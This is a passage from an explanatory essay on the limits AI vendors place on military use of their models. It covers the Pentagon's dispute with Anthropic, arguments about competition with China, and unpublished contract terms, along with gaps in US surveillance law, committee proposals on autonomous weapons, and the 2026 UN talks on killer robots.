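Another argument for dropping limits is competition with authoritarian states. If American companies restrict their own armed forces and Chinese companies don't restrict theirs, China gets the better weapons, and the countries most likely to respect human rights end up weaker. According to Rosen, Hegseth's January strategy makes this argument, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "imperfect alignment" means that AI may not do what people intend.

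How much a vendor's limits weaken a military depends on which use they ban. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would do little or nothing to weaken the United States in a war with China. A ban on autonomous weapons could do more, because a drone that needs an operator's approval becomes useless when an enemy jams its radio link, while one that chooses its own targets can keep fighting. But if Anthropic is right that its model isn't yet reliable enough, putting it in such a drone would give the United States an unreliable weapon. The disagreement is then about how good the models are, which changes within months.

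The argument would also justify an army in dropping every restraint its rivals ignore, including much of the law of war. Democracies accept those restraints partly because they don't want to win by just any means, and partly because brutality loses them allies.

Rosen thinks that punishing Anthropic may have helped China. Chinese state-affiliated commentators presented the dispute as proof that the American system is unstable and that China's close integration of industry and army works better. Rosen adds that rivals could learn from the public arguments and court papers, in unusual detail, how the Pentagon buys and governs AI. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a free-market group, told the D.C. Circuit that the measures denied Anthropic the scale to compete with foreign developers, according to BCLP, the law firm that drafted its brief. That prediction now looks wrong, since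 Anthropic went public in November at a value of well over a trillion dollars. Rosen's point about what rivals could learn is more plausible, but nobody outside the rivals' governments can measure how much they learned.

### Trust and terms that nobody can read

Companies also defend limits as a way to keep the trust of their staff and the public. Engineers with a choice of employers may avoid one whose work they are ashamed of, and customers may avoid a product they associate with weapons. There is some evidence that staff care. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported that more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But Google signed its own classified agreement the following month, so a company can evidently go ahead even if it disappoints such employees.

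Trust also mainly benefits the company. Unless outsiders can read the terms, a vendor could earn trust with a limit that sounds strict but forbids very little. Rosen criticises OpenAI's agreement on these grounds. The company and the Pentagon negotiated its safeguards in a hurry, behind closed doors and without oversight by Congress, and can change them in the same way.

Private terms are uneven as well. Two military units doing the same job may work under different rules because one uses Google's model and the other uses OpenAI's. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's forbid mass surveillance of foreigners. This omission is hard to defend morally. The Catholic scholars based their objection to mass surveillance on human dignity, which doesn't depend on nationality. Limiting the protection to Americans more likely reflects American law and the terms a vendor could hope to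 get from an American customer.

Vendors could answer part of this criticism by publishing the clauses that limit use. A clause banning autonomous weapons seems unlikely to reveal a military secret. But only a law could make the terms uniform or give the people they protect a right to enforce them.

### Waiting for the law

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology think vendors' limits matter because the law has gaps. In a brief filed with the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they argued that no statute stops agencies from buying personal data without a warrant, and that AI lets agencies use this data to track people's movements, monitor what they say and profile them in large numbers. They concluded that Anthropic's call for strict limits was critical to protecting privacy.

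Rosen sees the same gaps but argues that contracts are no substitute for public rules. The two positions are compatible, since contracts may still be better than nothing until those rules exist. Thayer and Ghost Robotics also want public authorities to decide. Given this agreement, the practical question is whether lawmakers are setting the rules.

Congress came fairly close to restricting government surveillance in April 2024, when the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to collect. The Senate never voted on it.

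Two committee proposals on weapons do not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee planned to write the Pentagon's human-judgement standard into the 2027 defence bill, and the House committee planned to extend the directive to mission planning. The two chambers must agree on one text, and committee provisions are often dropped before the final version.

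The Senate provision would stop the Pentagon from weakening its own standard, but that standard permits autonomous weapons. Writing the standard into law would not give Anthropic the ban it wanted, and might strengthen the Pentagon's claim that elected lawmakers had considered such weapons and allowed them.

International law has moved even more slowly. In November 2026 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a review conference. Founders of robotics and AI companies had appealed to the same treaty in 2017. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of the year, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate"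 a possible accord by 2028. The wording left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people could view it favorably or unfavorably. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A treaty from this process would probably be weak. States that want a stronger one could negotiate it elsewhere, as others did when they banned landmines in 1997, but the main military powers might not join.

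Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular for blocking stronger language. That weakens the Pentagon's argument that vendors should leave these decisions to the law, because the US government helped keep that law from being written. A vendor that waited for a treaty would have to wait until at least 2028, and the treaty would depend partly on the consent of its own customer, the US government.

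A vendor could write its limit to expire once Congress or a treaty sets a binding rule on the same use. That would answer much of the complaint about private companies making policy. It would not help a vendor whose objection is moral, because the new rule might allow the use it thinks is wrong. Such a vendor could still decline the sale, a right that even Thayer accepts.
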